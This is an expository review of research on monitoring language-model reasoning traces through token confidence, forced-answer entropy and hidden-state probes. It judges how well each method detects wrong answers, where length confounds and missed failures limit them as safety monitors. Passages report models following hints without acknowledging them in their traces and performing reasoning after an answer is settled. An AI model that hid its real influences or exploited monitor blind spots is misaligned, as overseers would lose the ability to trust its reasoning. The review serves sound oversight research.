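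Mallappa measured this drift by computing the spectrum of the confidence sequences. Any sequence of numbers can be written as a sum of slow and fast waves, and the spectrum gives the strength of the waves at each frequency. In the confidence sequences, the slow waves were by far the strongest. Engineers call this a 1/f pattern because the strength is roughly inversely proportional to the frequency.

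To test the explanation, the study tracked the lowest group confidence in traces of at least 6,144 tokens as the prefix grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. The score fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Because the study compared each trace with itself, differences between traces can't explain the drop.

Mallappa then repeated the measurement on two altered copies of each sequence. One copy had the same values in random order, which destroys the slow drift, and its score fell by only 0.15. The other kept every wave at its original strength but shifted the waves to random positions. This preserves the drift but breaks up any event, such as a sudden collapse, that depends on several waves lining up. This copy's score fell by 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K, more than the real traces' scores did. Slow drift alone can therefore produce the whole fall, without any breakdown in the reasoning.

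The same pattern appears among correct MATH500 traces, where the lowest group confidence had a rank correlation of −0.50 with length, compared with −0.08 for average confidence. Longer correct traces tended to have only slightly lower average confidence, but their minimums were lower. A monitor that stops a trace when group confidence falls below a fixed threshold would therefore tend to stop long traces, including some that would have reached the correct answer.

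The minimum matters less on GSM8K, where 75% of the answered traces were shorter than 2,048 tokens. Such a trace has only one window, so its score is its average confidence. Average confidence also fell with length on GSM8K, with a correlation of −0.50 among correct traces, and the drift doesn't explain why.

### What remains after length

Some of the information in the spectrum remained after length was removed. Wrong traces had more variation at the highest frequencies, where confidence rises and falls every two or three tokens. Mallappa scored traces by how little of this variation they had. The length-removed AUROC was 0.554 on MATH500 and 0.549 on GSM8K, and the GSM8K interval, from 0.494 to 0.599, just includes chance (0.5).

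The classifier in the table above, which weighs fluctuations at eight speeds, did better on GSM8K. It came close to chance on MATH500, possibly because it had only about 25 problems to learn from in each round of training. Combining the jitter score with length did no better than length alone on either benchmark. Correct traces had slightly more variation with a period of about 18 tokens, roughly the length of a short sentence or one step of an equation. Mallappa suggested that correct reasoning may have a steadier rhythm, but did not test this.

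None of the scores reliably improved voting accuracy either. Keeping between 6% and 75% of the answered traces gave accuracies of 89.0% to 92.0% on MATH500, compared with 92.0% for the full vote. On GSM8K, accuracies ranged from 87.7% to 93.3%, compared with 91.0% for the full vote.

The audit covers one small model, two mathematics benchmarks and a single sampling temperature. DeepConf's largest reported gains are for bigger models on harder problems, where traces are longer and length may relate to correctness differently. Mallappa says the results do not show that confidence filtering fails in that setting.

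Some evidence suggests that confidence carries more information in larger models. *U-Space* tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small on four benchmarks. It divided the answers from each model and benchmark into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. With this control, the AUROC for length alone fell from 0.686 to 0.524, while the AUROC for average token confidence over the whole response fell by only 0.018, from 0.678.

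This makes it unlikely that average confidence is just a proxy for length in those models. But the answers within each group came from different questions, so some of the remaining signal may reflect question difficulty. The study also left out the lowest group confidence, which is the score the drift argument is about. Its entropy results do fit that argument, since the highest entropy at any single token lost 0.050 under the length control, while average entropy lost only 0.015.

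### Stopping traces compared with sampling fewer

A monitor that watches a trace as it grows must detect when a drop in confidence has lasted long enough to matter. Engineers have studied this kind of problem, called change detection, since the 1950s. The classic method, CUSUM, adds up evidence of a sustained drop and discards isolated dips.

Mallappa applied it to confidence. Four warm-up traces for each problem supply a baseline average and standard deviation, and z_t is the number of standard deviations by which the current token is above the baseline. The detector then updates a running total,

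S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} − z_t − κ),

and stops the trace when the total exceeds a limit h. The constant κ sets the smallest drop that counts. Suppose κ is 0.5 and h is 5. A single token two standard deviations below the baseline adds 1.5 to the total, and three ordinary tokens bring it back to zero. If confidence stays one standard deviation below the baseline, each token adds 0.5, and the alarm goes off at the eleventh token.

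Mallappa simulated several stopping rules on the finished traces, including CUSUM and DeepConf's moving average. A stopped trace was excluded from the vote but still counted towards the compute used. The natural comparison is to run fewer traces and let them all finish, which requires no monitoring.

| MATH500 accuracy | Half the full cost | 70% of the full cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer traces | 90.0% | 90.8% |
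| Best stopping rule at half cost | 88.4% | – |
| CUSUM | – | 89.4% |
| 2,048-token moving average | – | 88.7% |

On GSM8K, all these methods were within 0.6 points of each other at compute budgets from 40% to 70%. Length can rank finished traces well but still be a poor criterion for stopping them early. Cutting every trace off at a fixed length did far worse on both benchmarks because it removed long traces that would have voted for the right answer.

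The gaps on MATH500 amount to three or four problems out of 200, so they don't prove that stopping lowers accuracy. But they do mean that a confidence rule's token savings need to be compared with the savings from sampling less. Voting accuracy is also an indirect test for a safety monitor, which has to judge a single trace without others to outvote it.

### NeuralConf and the missing length test

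The scores so far summarize the trajectory using rules chosen in advance, which might miss patterns that a trained network could find. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) built such a network, called NeuralConf. Its only input is the sequence of token confidences, calculated as in DeepConf with the 20 most likely tokens. It does not receive the question, the text of the trace, the hidden states or the answer.

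NeuralConf takes the last 2,048 confidences of a trace. It pads shorter traces with zeros at the start and uses a mask to mark the padding. A small convolutional network then slides learned filters along the sequence. These can respond to a local pattern, such as a dip followed by a recovery, wherever it occurs. The network pools the filters' responses into one summary of the trace, leaving out the padded positions, and turns this summary into a score between 0 and 1. It is trained on traces labelled only by whether the final answer was right.

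The researchers used the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model as Mallappa. They took 1,200 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and a set of science and mathematics subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and sampled 128 traces per question. They used 600 of each benchmark's questions for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. They kept all the traces for a question in the same group, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising how confidence behaves on a particular question.

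The comparison with tail confidence is the most useful for judging whether the shape of the trajectory matters, because tail confidence averages the same values that the network receives. NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than tail confidence on all three benchmarks at every input length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. The paper plots these results without printing the values, so the exact size of the advantage is unclear. NeuralConf's AUROC rose with input length and then levelled off, while the AUROC of tail confidence often stopped improving at moderate lengths or got worse.

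NeuralConf improved accuracy slightly over a plain vote, from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. It beat the best version of tail confidence by about one question in 300 on each benchmark.

To find where in the trace the signal lies, Liu and colleagues gave the network a window of 64 tokens and moved it along the sequence. Windows near the end generally gave a higher AUROC than earlier ones, and the last tokens of a trace generally did better than the same number from its beginning. This fits the DeepConf experiments, in which confidence over the first tenth of a trace was useless for choosing votes. A monitor that has to act early would therefore miss the best evidence, which comes when the model has nearly finished and may already be stating its answer.

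The result was also weaker on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions about logical reasoning with plausible wrong options. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, NeuralConf and tail confidence were both only modestly above chance. Both improved with a 7-billion-parameter model, and tail confidence nearly matched NeuralConf when averaged over the longest stretch of tokens.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Mallappa tested NeuralConf against trace length, even though its input can reveal length. In Mallappa's data from the same model, three quarters of the answered GSM8K traces were shorter than 2,048 tokens. NeuralConf receives the whole of a trace this short, but only the end of a longer one. The mask keeps the padding out of the summary, but the network may still learn to recognise an opening and treat it as a sign of a short trace. Longer inputs would include the openings of more short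 traces, which could account for some of the rise in AUROC with input length.

Padding can't explain all of NeuralConf's advantage over tail confidence, because the advantage remained with inputs of 4 or 64 tokens, which would rarely need padding. The paper also plots the network's internal summaries for traces of at least 2,048 tokens, and right and wrong answers separate more clearly there than in the raw confidences. But long and short traces may end differently, so even an unpadded input could carry information about length.

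The reported AUROC also pools traces from 300 different questions, so some of NeuralConf's advantage may come from recognising hard questions. Liu and colleagues already have 128 traces for every test question, so they could calculate AUROC within each question after removing the effect of length.

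## Cutting the trace short and forcing an answer

Stopping the model partway through its reasoning and making it answer is a more direct approach than scoring token confidence. Repeating this at successive points in the trace shows which conclusion the model favours at each point and how strongly.

### How to get an answer from an unfinished trace

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which adapts a test that Tamera Lanham and colleagues published in 2023. Researchers cut a finished trace after one step, then add the marker that ends the model's thinking and the opening words of an answer, such as "The answer is". The model must complete the sentence without further reasoning. Researchers repeat this after every step, and once before the first, to get a series of forced answers.

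There are two common ways to turn forced answers into a trajectory. One is to record the probability of the model's final answer at each cut, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did for multiple-choice questions. This takes only one forced answer per cut, but it requires token probabilities and a finished trace. The other is to sample several answers at each cut and measure how much they disagree, which requires only the model's text and works before the trace is finished.

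Some versions let the model reason a little further before answering. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) let the model continue from each prefix for up to 150 tokens and took the number at the end as its answer. Whole traces in that study averaged only 235 tokens, so the model could often finish much of the problem in the continuation. The method therefore measures the answer the trace is likely to reach rather than the answer the model would give if stopped at the prefix.

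A method called TRACE also applies forced answers to reward, and *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) compares them with probes.

### Measuring disagreement among the answers

Answer entropy uses the same formula as token entropy, but applies it to whole answers. If the sampled answers at step k fall into groups with shares q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, then

H_k = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + q₃ ln q₃ + …).

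Suppose three of five sampled answers agree, and the other two differ from them and from each other. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.322 = 0.950 nats. If all five agree, the entropy is zero. Here are two imaginary traces with four steps each.

| Cut after | Trace A: votes | Trace A: entropy | Trace B: votes | Trace B: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2-2-1 | 1.055 | 2-2-1 | 1.055 |
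| Step 2 | 3-2 | 0.673 | 4-1 | 0.500 |
| Step 3 | 4-1 | 0.500 | 3-1-1 | 0.950 |
| Step 4 | 5-0 | 0 | 5-0 | 0 |

Both traces start at 1.055 and end at zero, so they have the same total drop and final value. Trace A falls at every step, but trace B rises once, by 0.450, when one of the four agreeing answers changes to a new one.

### Whether a steady fall predicts a right answer

Zhao tested whether traces like A are more reliable than traces like B. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, generated one trace for each of 300 GSM8K problems, and Zhao sampled five continuations after each step. A trace counted as steady if its answer entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats between steps, so the entropy could stay level or fall.

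Steady traces were right 68.8% of the time and the others 46.8%, a gap of 21.9 points before rounding (95% interval 9.5 to 34.3). The total drop in entropy did not predict correctness (rank correlation −0.06). The average drop was slightly larger for wrong traces (0.68 nats) than for right ones (0.59 nats). Zhao attributes this to traces that converged quickly on a wrong answer.

Zhao then ran the same model on two full benchmarks and repeated the 300-problem test with Mistral-7B.

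| Run | Problems | Steady traces | Accuracy, steady | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K pilot | 300 | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all of GSM8K | 1,319 | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 300 | 39.7% | 72.3% | 37.6% |

Accuracy also fell as the number of rises grew. On MATH-500 it was 63.7% with no rises, 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. The size of the largest rise made no measurable difference in the pilot. When Zhao used only the first two changes in entropy, the pilot gap was still 16.7 points, so some of the signal came early.

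Even so, a rise in entropy is a weak sign of error. The rule would have flagged 42 of the pilot's 111 wrong answers (38%) and 37 of its 189 right answers (20%). (Zhao's text describes 42 of the unsteady traces as correct, but the accuracy figures imply that 37 were correct and 42 were wrong.) The rule's AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.591.

The steady-fall rule also did not clearly beat simpler scores. Zhao compared them using a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate as a system answers a growing share of problems, starting with those ranked most reliable. A smaller area under this curve is better. The area was about 0.398 for random ranking, 0.311 for the steady-fall rule, 0.313 for entropy at the final step and 0.310 for trace length.

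The rule did look better at one point on the curve. When the system answered 73.7% of the problems, its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 65.2% for final-step entropy and 65.6% for length. But 73.7% is exactly the share of traces that the rule marks as steady, so this point favors it most. At the same coverage, sampling three complete traces per problem and keeping the answers with the most agreement reached 70.6% accuracy and used 831 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,500 for Zhao's method.

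The pilot run was also unusual. The model got 63% of the problems right, but the full-benchmark figures imply about 89.5% for the same model and set of problems. A random sample of 300 would almost never differ by that much, so something else about the run was probably different. Three more runs of 300 problems with new random seeds had higher accuracy and smaller gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points (mean 9.1). The effect was positive every time, but around 10 points is a better estimate of the gap for this model on GSM8K than the headline 21.9.

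### How chance can make entropy rise

With only five samples per step, entropy can rise even when the model's answer probabilities have not changed. Suppose the model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time after every step. Five new samples will then have higher entropy than the previous five about 33% of the time, compared with about 5% if the split is 99% to 1%.

A model that is uncertain throughout will therefore produce more rises than one that is nearly sure throughout, even if neither changes its view. This means the steady-fall rule partly measures how uncertain the model is overall, which can reflect a hard problem. Extra samples don't remove the effect. With ten per step, the 80–20 model shows a rise about 39% of the time, because exact ties become rarer. In Zhao's data, the share of steady traces similarly falls from 84.3% with three samples to 73.7% with five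 and 69.8% with ten.

Zhao's results were identical for every tolerance from zero to 0.10 nats, but this robustness check is less informative than it appears. Five answers can split in only seven ways, and the two closest entropies, for 3-1-1 and 2-2-1 splits, are 0.105 nats apart. As long as all five samples contain an answer, no tolerance in the tested range can change the result.

Zhao tried to control for length and difficulty by adjusting for trace length, question length and the agreement among three separate traces. The odds of a right answer were still about 2.4 times as high for steady traces, which makes it less likely that difficulty explains the whole gap. Comparing traces of the same problem would be a stronger test, but it needs several cut-up traces per problem, and Zhao had only one.

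### A larger reproduction favours the final value

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the test with four models on all of GSM8K and MATH-500, after publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan. The protocol differed from Zhao's in several ways. For example, Cochran sampled the traces at a higher temperature and split them at blank lines into at most eight pieces.

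| Model and benchmark | Steady traces | Accuracy gap (points) | Correlation of total drop with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 56.3% | 9.6 | −0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 14.6% | 27.5 | 0.414 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 69.3% | 20.7 | 0.030 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 30.2% | 7.5 | 0.163 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 51.1% | 21.9 | 0.126 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 15.7% | 21.9 | 0.370 |
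| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 1.3% | 48.9 | 0.459 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 0.6% | 10.0 | 0.379 |

Steady traces were more accurate in every row, and the interval for the gap excluded zero in all but the last. The six rows for chat models confirm Zhao's main finding. But the claim that the total drop is uninformative held only for Qwen and Mistral on GSM8K. Zhao had measured it only in the GSM8K pilot, so the other results don't contradict any figure in that study, but they do mean the claim doesn't generalise.

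The rule was almost useless for the distilled reasoning model because hardly any of its traces were steady. The two gaps in the table are based on 17 and 3 steady traces. Longer traces have more cuts, and so more chances for a rise. Cochran's limit of 600 tokens also stopped many of this model's traces before they reached an answer. The number of rises was more useful. It was associated with errors in all eight rows, with correlations from −0.108 to −0.338.

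Cochran also compared the shape of the entropy trajectory with its final value. Entropy at the last cut had a higher AUROC than the steady-fall rule in all eight rows. That comparison slightly disadvantages the steady-fall rule, which gives only a yes or no and so cannot rank traces within either group. But final entropy also had a higher AUROC than the number of rises, which can take many values, in seven of the eight rows. It also takes less compute, because it needs forced answers at only one point.

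Part of this advantage comes from how Cochran scored correctness. Cochran graded the majority answer among the last five samples, and final entropy measures agreement among those same five. In a follow-up run with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, Cochran graded the trace's own answer instead. The AUROC of final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the AUROC of the number of rises stayed at 0.660, so final entropy's lead shrank by about two thirds.

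The shape of a trajectory also depends on where the trace is cut. The models were instructed to put each step on its own line, but the software split the text only at blank lines. This gave a median of 2 pieces for Mistral and 7 for Qwen, whereas splitting at every line would have given 8 and 25. Mistral's high share of steady traces on GSM8K may therefore be partly due to its text being split into fewer pieces. A monitor would have to settle on a splitting rule before it could compare trajectories across models.

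### Confidence that grows in right and wrong traces alike

*The Cost of Reasoning* tracks how the confidence of Qwen3-VL-8B, an image-and-text model, changes as it reasons through MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images. The researchers cut each trace at successive tokens, added the tag that opens an answer, and measured how far the probability of the model's eventual answer had risen above its value with no reasoning. On average, confidence grew along almost the same curve in right and wrong traces, so the rise did not by itself indicate a correct answer.

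The researchers' explanation is that a trace reaches a conclusion before the formal answer begins, so the answer is easy to predict from the text above it, whether or not it is correct. To test this, they masked every mention of the final answer in the trace and measured the answer's probability again. They used 3,900 questions from OK-VQA, which asks about everyday images, and scored how well the probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

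| Reasoning given to the model | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.141 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| No trace | 0.498 |

Removing the answer from the trace restored nearly all of the ranking ability lost through reasoning. Random masking restored much less, so the loss of text can't explain most of the recovery. The same test on MathVista gave a smaller improvement, from 0.115 to 0.200, perhaps because a mathematical trace can imply its answer without stating it.

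This result counts against using the growth of confidence as a signal, but it doesn't rule out other features of the trajectory's shape. Averaging the curves smooths out reversals in individual traces, and subtracting the starting probability hides any difference in the level of confidence between right and wrong answers. A direct test of Zhao's rule would count how many times confidence falls in each trace before averaging.

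Agreement among separately generated answers remained a much better signal than answer probability when the model reasoned. On MathVista, reasoning raised the ranking score for agreement from 0.345 to 0.684 and lowered the score for answer probability from 0.432 to 0.219. But each of those answers had its own trace. Forced answers from a single prefix all depend on the same text, so a wrong conclusion there can bias them all towards the same error.

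Text-only reasoning models also become confident when they are wrong. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems, cut them at several points, and sampled eight answers at each cut. Answer entropy fell along similar curves for both models and across difficulty levels, and it ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. They therefore left it out of their analysis of what predicts correctness. But they judged this from plotted averages and did not report how well the remaining differences in entropy separated right answers from wrong ones.

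By contrast, *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) reports that entropy over the answer fell faster and stayed lower in correct traces than in incorrect ones across seven areas of mathematics. Each curve averages over a set of problems, and the incorrect traces were typically longer, so some or all of the gap could be due to easier problems in the correct group.

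The timing of the last cut may help explain why Cochran found final entropy useful and Feng and colleagues did not. In 65 of the 67 finished traces in a sample Cochran examined closely, the last usable cut came before the step where the model states its answer. Feng and colleagues' curves run to the end of the trace, where the conclusion is already written. Disagreement among sampled answers may still be informative shortly before the model writes its conclusion, then vanish once the model can copy that conclusion into every answer.

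### Entropy hides which answer is ahead

Suppose four of five forced answers are 12 and one is 18. After another step, four are 18 and one is 12. Answer entropy is 0.500 both times, so Zhao's rule would count this as steady even though the leading answer has changed. Tracking the share of forced answers that match the eventual answer, 18, would show the switch, because that share rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

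*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by recording the share of every answer at each cut. Across sixteen models and four benchmarks, it finds traces for the same question that have similar entropy curves but move between answers quite differently. Its measures include how often the leading answer changes, how often an abandoned answer returns, and how early one answer takes a lasting lead.

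Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call a change in the leading answer a rescue when the right answer starts behind and finishes ahead, and an escape when the right answer leads at first and then permanently loses its lead. A monitor can detect both, but it can't distinguish them without the right answer. High-accuracy combinations of model and task had fewer changes per step, about 0.7 standard deviations below the average for the task. This compares models, so it doesn't show that a trace with a change is more likely to be wrong than another trace from the same model.

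In their study of the stepwise informativeness assumption, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues scored each trace by a correlation that is positive when answer entropy falls as the true answer gains probability. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on algebra problems from MATH, where the true answer usually became less likely as the model grew more certain. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger chat model, scored 0.73 on the algebra problems.

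The negative figure for the distilled model may be partly an artefact of the study's 600-token limit on traces. When Cochran sampled 50 MATH-500 problems, only 40% of this model's traces finished within that limit, so many of the answers treated as final may have come from unfinished traces.

The positive correlations don't seem to come from length alone. Shuffling the tokens within each prefix, which kept its length the same, reduced the correlation for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems from 0.74 to about zero, so the order of the tokens mattered. This is better evidence against a pure length effect than there is for any of the token-confidence scores.

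### Flat and moving trajectories in different models

The normal shape of a trajectory varies with how developers trained the model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared eight models' answers before and after reasoning, using multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic and graduate-level science, and from law-school entrance tests. Distilled reasoning models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

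In the distilled models, confidence in the eventual answer often jumped near the end of the trace, frequently at the last step, so cutting the trace early would have given a monitor little idea of the final answer. In the other models, confidence usually changed less over the trace. When the reinforcement-trained models changed an answer, they were more likely than the chat models to be correcting a mistake.

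Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the analytical reasoning section of the law-school test, one reinforcement-trained model, Qwen3-32B, scored 32% without a trace and 89% with one, so it must have changed at least 57% of its answers. Its curves were flat on many other tasks. A model with a flat trajectory on one task can therefore still depend heavily on its trace for another.

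Some of the change in distilled models' confidence over a trace may come from forcing the answer. Without a trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 19% on commonsense questions with five options, which is about chance. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size, scored 87%. Yet the distilled model scored 86% without a trace on law-school reading comprehension. A model with that score probably doesn't lack nearly all common sense, so the first forced answers may have failed because the model performs poorly on some prompts when its reasoning is skipped. Confidence could then rise along the trace partly because an interruption is less unusual later in the reasoning.

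Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether the trajectory's shape reveals an influence that the trace does not mention. Besides the hint about a Stanford professor, they used a less obvious one, placing a block of data before the question with a field that named an answer. Among answers that changed to match a hint, they measured how often the trace gave the hint as a reason, correcting for random changes. The rates were 0 to 11% for chat models and 33 to 72% for reinforcement-trained ones. The smallest distilled model acknowledged the professor hint 42 to 46% of the time, but the hidden field at most 2%.

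The shape of the confidence trajectory depended more on the type of model than on whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Confidence rose over the trace in the two smaller distilled models and stayed flat in the reinforcement-trained ones, with little difference between traces that acknowledged the hint and traces that didn't. The researchers had expected flat trajectories when a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, because the hint would have settled the answer before the reasoning began.

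## Probes that read the coming answer and its correctness

A probe computes a score from hidden states the model has already produced, so a monitor can run it at every token while the model continues to write. Forcing an answer, by contrast, interrupts the model, and some models answer badly when their reasoning stops early.

Researchers train probes to predict either which answer the model will give or whether an answer is right. For example, if the right option is B but the model is going to choose C, a good probe for the coming answer would output C, and a good probe for correctness would give a low score. Training a correctness probe requires an answer key, but a probe for the coming answer can use the model's own final answers as labels.

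### Training a probe and running it along a trace

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, save its hidden states at chosen tokens and layers, and label each one with the target. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies every number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w is the list of weights, w·h is the sum of each weight times the matching number in the hidden state, and b is a learned constant. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only three. With weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.2, the hidden state (2, −1, 0.5) gives a total of 0.7 and a probability of 0.67. If the hidden state 100 tokens later is (1, −2, 1.5), the total is −1.0 and the probability falls to 0.27. Computing the probability at every token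 produces a trajectory.

As with NeuralConf, a fair test uses questions that never appeared in training.

One token's hidden state may not contain enough information to predict the model's answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict which of four options the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would choose. Averaged over all positions in the trace, the best was right 32% of the time, little better than chance. An attention probe, which classifies a weighted average of the hidden states of all tokens in the prefix, reached 88%. The weighting lets a few informative tokens count for more than all the filler around them.

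A more powerful probe might also work out the answer itself instead of reading what the model has computed. To check this, the researchers trained the same attention probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28%, about chance. This control is weak because random labels contain no pattern that a probe could apply to new questions.

### Reading whether an answer is right

Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it and try again, so one trace can contain several candidate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each of these intermediate answers was correct. They started a new chunk of the trace at each paragraph containing a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the answer key. The researchers merged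 any chunk that had no answer with a neighbour that had one.

The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the chunk. The probe was a two-layer network, though the search for the best settings also allowed a linear probe. The researchers kept the smallest of the ten most accurate candidates. It was linear in 15 of the 24 combinations of six models and four datasets, so the information is usually easy to extract.

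The AUROC figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Larger models generally gave better results. The AUROC exceeded 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on AIME, although that test had only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems.

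The probes were also well calibrated on the kind of problem they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues measured this by grouping answers with similar scores and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and its share of right answers. The average gap was below 0.10 in 18 of the 24 combinations and never above 0.14. It grew when they applied a probe to a new kind of problem. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on logic puzzles had average gaps of 0.17 to 0.31 on the three mathematics datasets. A monitor could still use such a probe to rank answers, but not to estimate the chance that an answer is right.

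Accuracy is a poor measure of the probe because most intermediate answers on the easier datasets are correct. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the probe reached 83% accuracy by marking nearly every answer as correct.

The same study tested whether a probe can predict correctness before the model has written the answer. It took the hidden state at the end of each paragraph and labelled it by whether the next intermediate answer was correct. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% one tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway and 74% just before the end, and peaked at 79%. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers in the training data were correct, so always predicting "correct" would probably do nearly as well as the peak. The AUROC also rose towards the answer, which is better evidence of a real signal.

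### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues then used the correctness probe to end traces early. In finished MATH traces from the 8-billion-parameter model, they stopped at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold and treated it as final. A threshold of 0.85 gave 88.2% accuracy with 24% fewer tokens, and a threshold of 0.90 gave 88.6%, the same as the full traces, with 19% fewer tokens.

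The probe also did better than stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers, reaching 87.4% against about 82.5% with a similar number of tokens. But a probe that only detected easy questions would also beat the fixed rule, since it would stop the model early on those and let it continue on the hard ones.

### Looking for the step where the reasoning fails

A reviewer would also like to know where a trace went wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can locate the failure, using hard mathematics problems and two sizes of Qwen3. They divided traces into steps of at least 400 tokens, cut them after roughly every second step, and sampled 4 to 16 continuations from each prefix. They used the share of continuations that reached the right answer to estimate whether the model could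 still recover.

The fatal step, which the study calls the PIT step, is the first one from which the share stays at or below 0.1 for the rest of the trace. Suppose the shares after steps 0 to 5 are 0.50, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0, where step 0 is the question alone. The share drops to 0 after step 2 but recovers to 0.25 after step 3, so the fatal step is step 4. Some failed traces have no fatal step, either because the model had almost no chance from the start or because the trace remains recoverable to the end.

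The researchers trained probes with three kinds of labels and compared the probes with a rule that ignores the hidden states and always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the fatal step.

| Training label | Result against the length rule |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer was right | Worse in every run (4B) |
| Share of continuations that succeed from each prefix | Worse in every run (4B and 8B) |
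| The fatal step itself | 46.3% of predictions hit, against 46.9% for the rule (4B) |

The length rule works fairly well because fatal steps come late, at a median of 70% through the trace in the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The failure-onset study described earlier found most errors near the start, but the two results are compatible because a model can make a mistake early and still have a chance to correct it much later.

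The hidden states may still contain some information about where the fatal step is. An average of five of the probes trained on the fatal step beat the length rule by 2.6 points under one of two training setups. In the larger model, a correctness probe also scored lower at the fatal step than at other steps in similar positions in the same trace, though this dip was not detectable in the smaller model. Labels based on so few continuations are also noisy, which limits how well any probe could score.

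The study's correctness probe was better at its main task, predicting whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both model sizes. But a classifier using eleven features of the visible text, such as backtracking frequency and sentence length, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead is real but smaller than the 0.05 minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance for concluding that the hidden states add information beyond the text.

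The probe also missed many failures despite its good average performance. The table gives the share of failed traces that it scored at 0.5 or above at the final step, rating the answer at least as likely to be right as wrong.

| Type of failed trace | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance from the start | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Fatal step partway through | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Recoverable to the end | 49.0% | 46.6% |

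The probe thus missed most of the failures from which the model could no longer recover. These traces may look finished, as correct ones do, though the study didn't test this explanation. A second probe, which used the same hidden states but was trained partly on success rates, reversed the order and scored recoverable traces higher than unrecoverable ones. The two probes differed in more than their labels, so the cause of the reversal is unclear, but it means that a probe's ranking of failures depends partly on how researchers trained it.

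### Reading which answer is coming

*Reasoning Theater* is about the other target, the answer the model will give. Boppana and colleagues investigated whether a reasoning model sometimes settles on an answer and then keeps writing as if it were undecided, which they call performative reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

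Three methods were used to predict the final answer from each prefix. The first was an attention probe on the model's hidden states, trained on prefixes of random length from MMLU-Redux traces. The second forced the model itself to answer from the prefix. The third was a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prefix and named the option the model seemed to have chosen, or none if the text showed no clear preference. The monitor was instructed not to solve the question.

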